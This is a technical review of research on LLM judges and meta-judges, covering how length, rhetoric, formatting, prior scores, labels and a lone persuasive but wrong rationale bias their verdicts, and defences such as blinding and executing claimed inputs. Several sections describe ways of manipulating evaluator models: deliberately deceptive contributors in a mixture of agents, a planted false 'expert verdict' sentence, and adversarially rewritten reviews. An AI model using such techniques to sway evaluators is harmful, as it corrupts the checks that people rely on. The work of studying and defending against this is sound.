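This experiment does not isolate length, because the adversary wrote a new rationale for each condition. On the clear gender stories, the larger model's rationales grew from an average of 53 words to 254. Three paragraphs have room for more arguments, including invented ones, so the deciding model may have reacted to the added content. Padding the one-sentence rationale would have separated the effect of length from that of content. The researchers also lengthened only the rationales for the wrong answer, so the results don't show whether a long correct rationale would have helped as much as a long wrong one hurt.

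#### Credentials, logic and emotion

In the last manipulation, adversaries received an extra instruction to present themselves as credible experts, use logic and solid evidence, or appeal to emotion. This changed the length of their rationales by only about five words, so length cannot explain the results.

With three adversaries, none of the styles made Qwen2.5 7B reliably less accurate, and its accuracy rose slightly on some BBQ questions. Qwen2.5 14B was more susceptible. Claims of expertise and appeals to logic lowered its accuracy in every MMLU-Pro subject group, and all three styles lowered it by up to 7 points on the ambiguous stories but had no effect on the clear ones. Long arguments did sway the larger model on the clear stories, but the length test used one adversary instead of three, so the two results are not directly comparable.

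Claims of expertise come closest to changing only an argument's appearance, because they add no evidence about the question. The appeal to logic called for data and references, so it may have added false content as well as a more convincing tone. The baseline was also not fully neutral, because every adversary already had instructions to be persuasive, and one of the five basic prompts called for an argument that was "confident, logical, and impossible to doubt". The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding more rhetoric to text that was already assertive, and a comparison with plain rationales might have shown a larger difference.

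Ko and colleagues conclude that more capable models may be more sensitive to social persuasion. For length and rhetoric, the evidence comes from two sizes of one model family, both much less capable than the models of late 2026.

### A changed conclusion in every review

Conference reviews provide more direct evidence because they are evaluations. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, had GPT-4o write metareviews for 508 papers that a machine learning conference had accepted. The model read each paper, all its human reviews and the authors' reply, then gave a score from 1 to 10 and a decision.

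The researchers altered the reviews in three separate ways. They had GPT-4o rewrite them in a hostile tone, inserted three false criticisms into each one, or changed only the reviewer's rating, to "strong reject". They tested the metareviewer with three prompts. The first required only a score and a decision, the second required it to rate contribution, soundness and presentation first, and the third required short justifications. The table shows the average change in the overall score.

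| Change to the reviews | Score only | Ratings first | Justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tone | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.18 |
| False criticisms | +0.27 | +0.06 | +0.42 |
| "Strong reject" | −1.65 | −0.01 | −0.58 |

With two of the three prompts, the changed conclusion moved the score more than tone or false criticisms did. It raised the share of rejected papers by 45, 46 and 33 percentage points with the first, second and third prompts respectively. The 46-point rise is hard to reconcile with an average score that hardly moved, and there may be an error in the published tables.

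Li, Li and colleagues apparently changed every review of every paper to a strong reject, so their result can't show that one reviewer's conclusion overrides everything else in the pool. They report 5,880 inserted false criticisms, at three per review, which makes 1,960 reviews, and they report the same number of changed conclusions, an average of 3.86 per paper. It is reasonable for a metareviewer to lower its score when every reviewer recommends a strong reject, even if the text of the reviews is more favorable than their ratings. An experiment that changed one rating out of four would show how much weight a single conclusion carries.

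The comparison with tone is also uneven, because switching a favorable rating to the lowest possible one is an extreme change, while a hostile rewrite leaves the rating as it was. Oddly, hostile language and false criticisms raised the score, as did every change the researchers made to the papers and the authors' replies, including added typing errors. GPT-4o produced most of these edits, whereas a simple text replacement changed the conclusions, so the researchers suggest that GPT-4o favors its own text. If that is right, this bias may have hidden some of the damage from hostile tone. Having GPT-4o rewrite the reviews without making them hostile would have tested this.

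With the score-only prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell by 0.45 after the changed conclusions but rose by 0.49 after the false criticisms. The false criticisms also had the larger effect with the other two prompts. Conclusions therefore mattered most for GPT-4o with two prompts, but not for Gemini with any of the three.

### The same content in another format

Formatting alone can change which text a model selects. *Correct but Unselectable* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that score candidate answers to multiple-choice questions and select the best. One experiment changed only the marker before the chosen letter, from "Final answer:" to "Option", and left the reasoning and the letter unchanged. On the 381 questions that qualified for the test, 9.89% of the selections changed (uncertainty range 7.96% to 11.90%).

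Accuracy over all 512 questions fell by only 0.065 points because gains and losses nearly canceled out. The evidence is indirect because these selectors had 1.7 billion parameters and scored answers instead of reading a pool of rationales.

Larger judges respond to format too. Soumik showed his five judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists. The bias towards markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. When a prompt pools rationales from different models, one judge may write bulleted lists and another plain paragraphs, so the first could gain influence unrelated to its evidence.

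The developer can easily prevent this by requiring every judge to fill in the same fields and having a program strip out headings and bold text before it builds the pool. Neither step needs another model call or changes the claims in the rationales.

### What a cut removes

Length is harder to equalize, because shortening a rationale may remove its evidence. Suppose the judge who found the 9-result input wrote this:

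> The original function drops the last page when the division leaves a remainder. Adding 1 to the quotient fixes this for 10 results with 3 per page. But the patch also adds a page when there is no remainder, so for 9 results with 3 per page it returns 4 instead of 3.

The rationale has 54 words. If a program keeps only the first 27, only the first two sentences remain, and they read like an approval. The meta-judge then receives the verdict "incorrect" followed by reasoning that supports the opposite verdict, or, if the verdict came at the end and was cut too, what looks like a sixth approval. The cut removes the most useful evidence in the pool but leaves the five approvals almost intact, because they contain only the observation that one example works.

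Keeping the end instead would save this rationale but damage one that opens with the failing input and closes with general remarks. Cutting the end is especially risky because many judges reason before they conclude. In experiments on combined opinions, Shu showed judges at most 400 characters of each peer's reasoning and Farmanfarmaian cut each candidate solution at its first answer, but neither tested what the cuts removed.

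A fixed limit also treats rationales unequally. With a limit of 200 words, a 100-word approval is kept whole while a 400-word objection is cut off mid-sentence. Soumik's judges nearly always preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, so a meta-judge might miss the evidence that was cut and also mark the objection down for looking unfinished. Ma, Tang and colleagues found that incomplete candidates were often unusable. When they repaired fragments and inconsistent answer formats, the accuracy of the selected answers to school mathematics problems rose from 28.7% to 36.3%. The repairs included asking the model to finish its reasoning, so part of the gain came from new reasoning.

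#### Summaries

A summary can keep the 9-result input and cut the rest of the rationale, as in "It returns 4 pages for 9 results at 3 per page, but should return 3." A summary such as "one reviewer is concerned about exact divisions" is also short, but it gives the meta-judge nothing to check.

Model-written summaries don't reliably include what the next reader will need. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) tested this on a list of 64 multiplication problems. After every 2,048 tokens, the system discarded the model's working and kept only the question, the last 128 tokens and a summary of up to 128 tokens. The share of summaries that stated which problems were already done was 51.8% without special training and 90.0% with it. This task is far from judging, but it shows that a fluent summary can omit a fact the next step depends on.

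The results for shortened judgments look better, though they come from a less demanding test. *R3* (2025), which describes models trained to evaluate answers, had a model remove redundant steps from its reasoning. Human annotators rated 84 of the shortened versions for faithfulness, with an average score of 2.8 out of 3. Even with that average, a few summaries could have lost the decisive point. The prompt also told the model to preserve the original tone, so a confident rationale would stay confident. A summary written for a meta-judge should keep the factual claims and drop the tone.

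No published experiment appears to have tested a meta-judge on the same rationales in full, at matched lengths and as summaries, so a developer has to use cases with known answers to measure how much each option harms evaluations. Besides measuring accuracy, it also helps to count how often the shortened rationales keep the decisive fact. If only one judge found that fact and shortening keeps it 80% of the time, the meta-judge won't see it in one case in five and would have to find the fault by itself.

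#### Limits while the judge is writing

Giving each judge a length limit in advance is safer than cutting its text afterwards. The judge can then choose what to leave out, and the prompt can include an instruction to put the strongest specific evidence first. For the patch, each judge could fill in fields for the verdict, the input tested, the expected result and the actual result. The last three fields would be blank for the vague complaint, which would expose its weakness without any judgment about style.

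Giving every rationale the same word limit still doesn't make the evidence equal. Fifty words are enough to give a failing input but may be too few to explain a gap in a long proof, and a judge with little to report may use all fifty anyway. A judge can also invent a failing input that fits the fields as well as a real one would.

The adjudicator in Hamdi and colleagues' engineering study has some protection against such omissions. Each judge gives only a short, evidence-based rationale for each label, but the adjudicator also receives the full record of the coding agent's work and the submitted program. If a rationale leaves out a relevant check, the adjudicator can still find it in the record. Hamdi and colleagues did not test how often it does.

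In the earlier example with a 2,000-token case, cutting each of the seven rationales from 500 tokens to 100 roughly halves what the meta-judge has to read. If a model writes the summaries, it offsets part of that saving because it has to read every full rationale first. If the prompt has room for the full case or the full rationales but not both, the case is usually the better choice, since a meta-judge can check even a short claim against complete code.

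## When one persuasive but wrong rationale decides the verdict

Suppose the programmer replaces the faulty page-count patch with a correct one. The new function adds the page size minus 1 to the number of results, divides by the page size, and rounds down. With 3 results per page, 10 results give 4 pages (12 / 3) and 9 results give 3 (11 / 3, rounded down). Six of seven judges approve the new patch. The seventh writes that for 9 results with 3 per page it returns 4 instead of 3. That claim is false, but it looks just as specific and convincing as it did when it was true of the old patch and decisive against it.

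If the meta-judge now answers "incorrect", this is capture. Unlike in majority anchoring, a minority, even a single judge, can decide the verdict because its rationale convinces the meta-judge. A meta-judge that always sided with the majority would not be misled by the seventh judge, but it would also have approved the old patch.

### Accepting true objections without accepting false ones

A meta-judge that cannot see the code reads the same objection to both patches. The objection is true of the old patch and false of the new one, so the meta-judge gets one patch wrong whether it accepts the objection both times or dismisses it both times. Telling it to take dissent more or less seriously only changes which patch it gets wrong. To get both right, it has to accept true objections more readily than false ones.

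The less often lone dissenters are right, the better a model reading the rationales must be at telling right dissenters from wrong ones to match the accuracy of a majority vote. In *Minority Sentinel*, when three models split two to one, the minority had the correct answer in 175 of 686 cases, or 25.5%. If the majority was right in all the others, the model would have to side with right minorities at 2.9 times the rate at which it sides with wrong ones to match the vote.

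In *RTLC* (2026), a model judges the same pair of answers several times, then reads all its judgments in a single call and writes a final verdict. On JudgeBench, the final verdict differed from the majority of the earlier ones on 24 items and was right on 18 of them. This is direct evidence that siding with a minority can improve accuracy, though with only 24 items, the true share of correct reversals could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 88%.

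Results on combined solutions are less encouraging. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, a plain judge read small models' solutions to school mathematics problems. It chose the right answer 89.6% of the time when the majority was right, but only 6.7% of the time when a minority was right. It therefore got wrong about a tenth of the cases that a majority vote would have got right, and corrected few of the others. On harder competition problems the figures were 83.3% and 72.7%, but each appears to come from only about a dozen problems.

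The paper's method shows a model only the steps where the solutions diverge. On the school problems, it was right in 97.3% of the cases where the majority was right and 65.4% of the cases where only a minority was. Both figures rose, so a model that reads the solutions better can make fewer errors of both kinds. Part of the gain may come from training that discourages the model from following the majority.

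### A lower threshold for approval

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured how far a single explanation can sway a judge. They showed an image, a question about it and a proposed answer to fourteen multimodal models (models that process images as well as text) and asked each model whether the answer was correct. The 180 questions concerned medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that are not there. Ninety-six of the proposed answers were wrong.

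The image, question and answer stayed the same, and only the accompanying explanation changed. The table shows averages over the 14 judges.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Each kind of explanation made the judges reject wrong answers less often, by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points, and deliberately persuasive explanations had no larger effect than plain justifications. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to about 56.5%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would therefore miss most of the decline in rejecting wrong answers.

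#### Criterion and discriminability

A judge can approve more wrong answers for two reasons. It may have lowered its decision criterion, the threshold of support an answer needs for approval, which makes it more lenient with right and wrong answers alike. Or it may have lost discriminability, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones wherever the threshold is set.

Cai and colleagues separated the two with signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no decisions. If *W* is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and *C* is the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

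discriminability = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*C*)

criterion = ½ × (*z*(*W*) + *z*(*C*))

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A lower criterion means approving more readily. With the averages in the table, a plain justification lowers the criterion from −0.46 to −0.84 and raises discriminability from 0.54 to 0.61.

Cai and colleagues analyzed each judge separately and found that explanations made the judges more lenient on average, lowering the criterion by 0.39 to 0.45. Discriminability, the ability to tell right from wrong, rose by an average of 0.04 to 0.09, which could be due to chance.

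A developer can counter a lowered threshold by setting a stricter standard for approval, but lost discriminability calls for better evidence or a better judge. In a test with ten judges, adding an instruction to decide conservatively increased the rejection rate for wrong answers by a quarter, compared with persuasive explanations alone. The effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B to a loss of 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

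#### What the explanation had to contain

Extra text alone did not cause the leniency. Generic filler that resembled an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation of a different question made them much stricter. Of the wrong answers that the judges called "definitely incorrect" when shown alone, they accepted 36% to 39% when a plausible explanation was added and 10% when the filler was added.

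Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive explanations. On 70 easier questions, they answered 93.2% correctly on their own, yet persuasive explanations lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. On the main questions, two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, went against the trend and rejected more wrong answers when an explanation came with them, although Luna became more lenient on a separate set of images.

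This evidence is indirect because each judge saw only one explanation, which always supported the answer, whereas a divided pool includes judges who argue against it. If the same change happened with objections, a meta-judge would accept more of them, whether true or false. When most lone objections are false, that by itself would lower its accuracy.

### Confident mistakes and the length of the argument

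In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had a judge model choose between two texts answering a question from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. One text explained the correct answer neutrally, and the other argued forcefully for a false one. The judge also rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The study tested five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and in each test the same model family wrote both texts and judged them.

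The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false text. ("Override" here has nothing to do with a vote.) A second measure gives more weight to confident decisions:

confidence-weighted rate = (sum of *c*ᵢ over the questions judged wrongly) / (sum of *c*ᵢ over all questions)

The confidence *c*ᵢ is the judge's own rescaled rating multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the likelier of the two choices. For example, if a judge gets 3 of 10 questions wrong, its plain rate is 30%. If its confidence is 0.9 when wrong and 0.5 when right, the weighted rate is 2.7 / 6.2, or 44%. Swapping the two confidence levels lowers the weighted rate to 19%. If the judge is equally confident in every answer, the two rates are equal.

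Agarwal and Khanna varied the word limit for both texts from 30 to 300. Most of the models had their lowest weighted rate at 90 to 120 words. At longer limits, the rate climbed again for Mistral 7B, stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B, and was higher again at 300 words for the Llama and Granite models. Agarwal and Khanna suggest, but did not test, that very short texts may leave out the detail that exposes a falsehood, while long ones leave more room for rhetoric.

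Both texts got longer together, unlike in the experiment by Ko and colleagues, where only a single adversary wrote at greater length. The results also don't isolate the effect of persuasion, because the judges never answered the questions without the texts. TruthfulQA targets beliefs that models often pick up in training, so a judge may have chosen the false text because it already agreed with it.

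### One deceptive contributor and a reader without the source

A persuasive but wrong rationale does the most damage when the model reading it has nothing to check it against. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested the robustness of a mixture of agents, in which several models write contributions and a final model, the aggregator, combines them. The system answered 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages, and the aggregator saw the contributions but not the passages.

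In the most severe case, each contributor had only part of the passage. The aggregator, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 37.9% with no contributions and 92.8% with honest ones. When one of the three contributors was deceptive, accuracy fell to 44.3%, and the aggregator chose the deceiver's answer about half the time. Leaving out the deceptive contribution raised accuracy by 45 points, even though this also removed part of the passage.

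One deceptive contributor did less harm in tests where every contributor had the whole passage. Accuracy fell most with Llama 3.1 8B as the aggregator, from 98.2% to 71.8%. It fell from 97.4% to 87.8% with the 70-billion-parameter version and from 99.0% to 91.8% with the 405-billion-parameter version.

Wolf and colleagues then tried four defences on the most severe case:

| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
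| None | 44% |
| Group similar contributions and tell the aggregator the groups | 55% |
| Run the aggregator on different subsets of the contributions and take a vote | 61% |
| Run it on the subsets, discard the smaller group of similar outputs and combine the rest | 80% |
| Group similar contributions and discard the smaller group | 82% |

The two best defences remove the minority. That suits this test, because the honest contributors had been told the right answer and the outlier was always wrong. In a pool about the old patch, the same filter could discard the 9-result input along with the vague complaint. Filtering this way protects against capture, but it also removes a correct objection when only one contributor raises it.

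### When deference does not explain the error

A meta-judge that accepts a false objection may have made the same mistake independently, rather than deferred to the objector. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (Ekekezie, 2026) tested this with a grader that always objected to a draft and a model that had to decide whether the objection was right.

In one example, a patient's record lists a "previous dose" of 15 mg and a "current dose" of 20 mg, and the draft proposes an increase to 25 mg. The draft must also name the previous dose, so the patient can return to it if there are side effects. The right answer is 20 mg, the dose before the proposed increase. A grader that relies on the record's label wrongly requires 15 mg. In other versions, the draft names 15 mg and the grader correctly marks it wrong, with or without explaining why.

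Six models, run at 21 settings of reasoning effort, accepted the grader's false objection in 1,310 of 4,200 trials (31.2%). They were not simply deferring to the grader, because they also rejected correct objections in 178 of 4,200 trials (4.2%) when the grader gave the reason and in 895 of 4,200 (21.3%) when it did not. GPT-5.2 without reasoning accepted every false objection and rejected 160 of 200 correct ones that lacked the reason. It agreed with either the grader or the draft, depending on which matched the label "previous dose".

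Matching labels explains both kinds of error, while deference explains only the false acceptances. Ekekezie does not rule out that deference contributed at some settings. In 176 of the 178 rejections of a well-explained objection, the model had stated the correct reading but followed the label instead. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to true and false objections, rose from 0.156 to 0.942 at the highest reasoning setting.

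The study used ten basic examples and one ambiguous word, so the percentages will not carry over to other objections. More generally, before calling an error "capture", a developer should check whether the meta-judge makes the same error when it sees the case without any rationales, and whether it also rejects true objections.

### How a message changes the decision inside the model

Developers often ask a meta-judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, hoping that this will make it check the rationales. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, examined when a model's decision changes. Three small open-weight models each answered questions, read responses from other copies of the same model, and answered again. In a control condition, they reconsidered their answers without seeing any other response.

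For every changed answer, Batra and colleagues cut off the model's new reasoning before its first word and forced it to choose at once. The forced choice already matched the new answer in this share of cases:

| Model | After reading peers | After reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two-thirds of the cases where the model changed its answer after reading peers, it was already leaning towards the new answer before it wrote any justification. If a meta-judge works the same way, its explanation for an override may justify a choice that the objection had already determined.

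Peers' reasoning had more influence than their answers alone. Showing Qwen only the peers' answers multiplied its odds of choosing a peer's answer over its own earlier one by about 1.8. Showing it only their reasoning multiplied those odds by about 3.7, although reasoning often reveals the answer. In Shu's study, adding short excerpts to bare verdicts had much less effect.

The same text influenced the models differently depending on its label. All three models gave more weight to a stated track record than to professional status, and text labelled as the model's own earlier opinion received far more weight than text attributed to a peer.

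Batra and colleagues also blocked the models' attention to the dissenting messages. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its prompt. Blocking it eliminated the messages' effect in Llama and Gemma, but about a fifth of the effect remained in Qwen, because most of Qwen's layers carry information forward by another route. A tool that monitors only attention could therefore miss some of a wrong rationale's influence. All three models had answered before they read their peers' messages, so the rates may differ for a meta-judge that has not already answered.

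### What access to the case changes

A false claim does much less damage when the model reading it can check the facts. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, write rulings in real US Supreme Court cases. One side's argument misstated a procedural fact, such as what the lower court had decided, but the models also had the correct record. Only 2.9% of the rulings repeated the misstatement as true.

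The same models also judged conference papers, with the full paper available. When three vague reviews opposed one specific review, the models followed the majority on 20% to 71% of the papers, depending on the model. In this study, they followed the majority far more often than they adopted a planted falsehood. But the two rates measure different things, because a ruling can repeat a false fact and still reach the right outcome, and some models would have agreed with the vague reviews after reading only the paper. On average, adding the reviews raised agreement by 17 points over reading the paper alone.

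The tasks also differed in how easily the models could check the answer. They could find what a lower court decided in one line of the record, but no single line settles whether a paper deserves acceptance. Even with the whole case to read, when two specific reviews disagreed with two vague ones, the models tended to side with the specific reviews, whether those favored acceptance or rejection.

#### Judges that find the truth and then defer

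Tools for checking help only if the judge bases its verdict on the results. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges the full record of an AI agent's work and the means to run code, query databases and inspect files. They then added one sentence falsely claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. The rate varied widely between tasks and tended to be lower where the judge had tests it could run.

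In 67% of the harmful changes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion in its own words and then adopted the note's verdict. The note contained no argument, so the judge deferred to a stated verdict alone. A detailed false rationale could do more harm, or it could do less by giving the judge something to refute.

With a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews, the note overturned 5% of Sonnet's correct verdicts, down from 18%. But it also corrected only 12% of the wrong verdicts, down from 30%, so the instruction prevented more than half of the useful corrections. In a related test, a note that stated there was a fault influenced Sonnet much more than one worded as a request to check for it. A program could therefore replace the seventh judge's claim with the question "Does the patch return 4 pages for 9 results?"

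A correct verdict doesn't prove that the judge checked anything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers read the reasoning behind a weak judge's correct rejections. Depending on the format, they classed 30% to 75% of these rejections as lucky because the judge had not done the work needed to justify them.

#### Running the claimed input

When a model reviews code, its objections can be checked automatically by running tests. This is worthwhile because false objections are common. Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that models often reject correct programs, and do so more often when the prompt also asks for an explanation and a corrected version. They propose running both the original program and the model's correction on tests, which can reverse the rejection if the original was correct.

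Running the disputed input once on each of the two page-count patches is enough to confirm the objection to the old patch and refute it for the new one. If the program removes a refuted objection before it builds the pool, the meta-judge cannot defer to it.

Running a function shows what it returns, but not what it should return. Suppose the seventh judge complains instead that the new patch returns 0 pages for an empty search, when the site needs one page to display "no results". Running the patch confirms the 0, but whether that is a fault depends on the requirements, and Brown and colleagues found that judges sometimes invent a requirement to justify a changed verdict. The meta-judge therefore needs the written requirements as well as the code.

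## Hiding verdicts, scores and names from the meta-judge

A single false sentence about an expert's verdict, without any supporting argument, was enough to make Brown and colleagues' judges abandon correct conclusions. The program that builds the pool can hide such information from the meta-judge. This is called blinding, and it makes sense when an item is likely to sway the meta-judge more than its value as evidence justifies. Silva and colleagues list scores, rationales, critiques and earlier judgments among the inputs researchers have given meta-judges, and each can contain several things worth hiding.

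| Hidden item | Failure it should prevent | What the meta-judge loses |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Following a conclusion without checking its reasons | The judge's conclusion where the rationale is ambiguous |
| Score | Drifting towards a number | How serious the judge thought a fault was |
| Vote count | Majority anchoring | How many judges agreed |
| Judge's name, model or credentials | Trusting a source instead of its evidence | The judge's known reliability |

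### What a rationale gives away

If the program deletes the verdict field from all seven judgments of the original, faulty page-count patch, any reader can still work out the verdicts from the rationales and count the five-to-two split. The 9-result rationale still ends with "it returns 4 instead of 3". The five approvals still contain the claim that the patched function gives the right number for 10 results, and the vague complaint still describes the change as careless.

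*PRIMEAPE* tested how often a classifier could infer from a judge's rationale which of three verdicts it supported. When the judge was wrong, the classifier recovered the wrong verdict 65.8% of the time. Masking explicit statements of preference reduced this to 59.0%, compared with about a third for guessing. The remaining text still contained clues to the verdict, and Farmanfarmaian's attempt to mask the final answers of candidate solutions had the same weakness.

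Stronger blinding means rewriting each rationale as a bare claim. The pool for the patch would then shrink to two lines:

- For 10 results with 3 per page, the patch returns 4.
- For 9 results with 3 per page, the patch returns 4.

The rewriting merges the five approvals into the first line and drops the vague complaint because it makes no claim. The meta-judge can still find that the patch is wrong, but only by working out that 9 results need 3 pages. Rewriting also takes another model call and carries the same risks as any summary.

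### A random score in the prompt

Scores are easier to hide than verdicts, since a rationale that supports a 3 out of 5 often fits a 4 as well. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested what an earlier score does to a judge. The judge graded an answer from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for accepting it, under three conditions:

1. The prompt contained only the task, the answer and the scoring rubric.
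2. The prompt also stated that the answer was a revision.
3. The prompt stated that the answer was a revision, gave an attempt number from 1 to 4, and showed a "prior score".

The prior score was a random number below 3.99, so it contained no information about the answer, but the judge was not told this. The study used 20 answers, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote them to be "competent but not exceptional". Eight models graded every answer 100 times in each condition at each of four temperatures. Of these 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 gave a usable score. The table compares the third condition with the first.

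| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma's average score barely moved, but it accepted noticeably fewer answers, so even a small drop can matter near the threshold. The average shift was only −0.05 in code review, compared with −0.28 to −0.34 in the other three categories, so a score might do less harm in a pool of rationales about a patch than in one about an essay.

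These figures measure the effect of the whole block of added text. The third condition contains an attempt number as well as a score, and the study didn't test an irrelevant number in the same place. The judges also saw one earlier score with no rationale, whereas a pool contains several scores and several rationales.

#### The size of the number

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether a lower prior score has a stronger effect on the new grade by showing GPT-4.1 one piece of creative writing with prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The writing's average grade was 5.00 with no added text, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 with the full block of added text. The probability that the grade began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to almost 100%, and it hardly depended on which prior score the model saw. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of this pattern, and the two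 larger Llama models showed almost no shift.

But the size of a prior score can matter, not just its presence. On a summarization task, GPT-4.1's grade rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score.

#### Warnings and step-by-step grading

On that summarization task, the researchers also tried two extra instructions. One told GPT-4.1 to analyze each criterion separately before scoring, and the other told it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

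| Extra instruction | Grade without the added block | Grade with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Analyze each criterion first | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither instruction reduced the shift. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer affected the grade, but the grade still fell by about as much as before.

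The warning worked better on categories than on scores. GPT-4.1 classified 441 human-labeled business messages as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. An earlier classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it did not see the earlier label and 11.3% when it did. When the researchers showed it a randomly chosen wrong label for each of the other 219 messages, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it adopted that label for 17 of the 167 messages it had classified correctly.

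With the warning, accuracy on those 219 messages was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was present. The warning therefore kept the label from lowering accuracy, but it reduced accuracy by about two points when there was no label. Step-by-step analysis gave no clear protection. Developers therefore need to test a warning on their own task before relying on it, whereas removing the score works on any task.

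### True, swapped and meaningless labels

*Faithful or Fabricated?* tested labels that name an answer's source. Five small open-weight judges compared two summaries of a document under five conditions:

- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: summary 1 has the label "LLM" (a language model), and summary 2 has a label for an older type of summarizing program.
- Flip: the two labels trade places.
- Placebo: the labels look credible but carry no information.
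- Reveal-after: the judge decides with the flipped labels, then sees the true ones and decides again.

In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so even the "true" labels described a difference that did not exist. Two people checked 100 pairs; one called 94 of them ties, and the other called 92 ties.

The study's measure of anchoring compares each labelled condition with the blind one:

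anchoring = *F* / (*F* + *O* + *T*)

Here *F* is the increase in the share of verdicts for the summary that the label favors, *O* is the increase for the other summary, and *T* is the increase in ties. Decreases count as zero. The result is 1 if every added verdict goes to the favored summary and 0 if none does.

#### Proof-Before-Preference

The paper's remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge collect evidence before it can state a preference:

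1. The judge writes short notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary. Every note has to quote or cite the passage that supports it, and the judge may not give scores or a verdict yet.
2. The program locks the notes, so the judge cannot edit them.
3. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the locked notes.
4. The scores, normally with equal weights, produce the ranking, and the judge justifies it in one sentence that refers to the notes.

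The labels stay in the prompt throughout, so this is an alternative to blinding. The researchers compared it with a direct verdict and with a prompt that asks the judge to consider the four criteria but doesn't lock any evidence. The table shows how often each judge preferred summary 1, first without labels and then with the true ones. The last column gives the share of verdicts that changed in the reveal-after condition.

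| Judge | Direct verdict | Criteria, no lock | Proof-Before-Preference | Changed after reveal: direct / Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% → 100% | 10% → 68% | 3.4% → 3.9% | 85% / 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% → 86% | 11% → 66% | 3.7% → 4.2% | 78% / 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% → 100% | 21% → 92% | 9.3% → 9.0% | 76% / 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% → 75% | 17% → 87% | 5.8% → 6.8% | 83% / 18% |
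| Zephyr-7B | 51% → 100% | 14% → 81% | 5.0% → 5.1% | 82% / 15% |

Judges that considered the criteria without locking the evidence were still influenced by labels. They called most pairs a tie when there were no labels, but nearly always picked a winner when there were.

The flipped labels make the result harder to interpret. With direct verdicts, the judges still preferred summary 1 in 75% to 100% of cases after the "LLM" label moved to summary 2, so they were evidently not just following the more impressive name. The paper describes this outcome as negligible anchoring in one place and strong anchoring in another.

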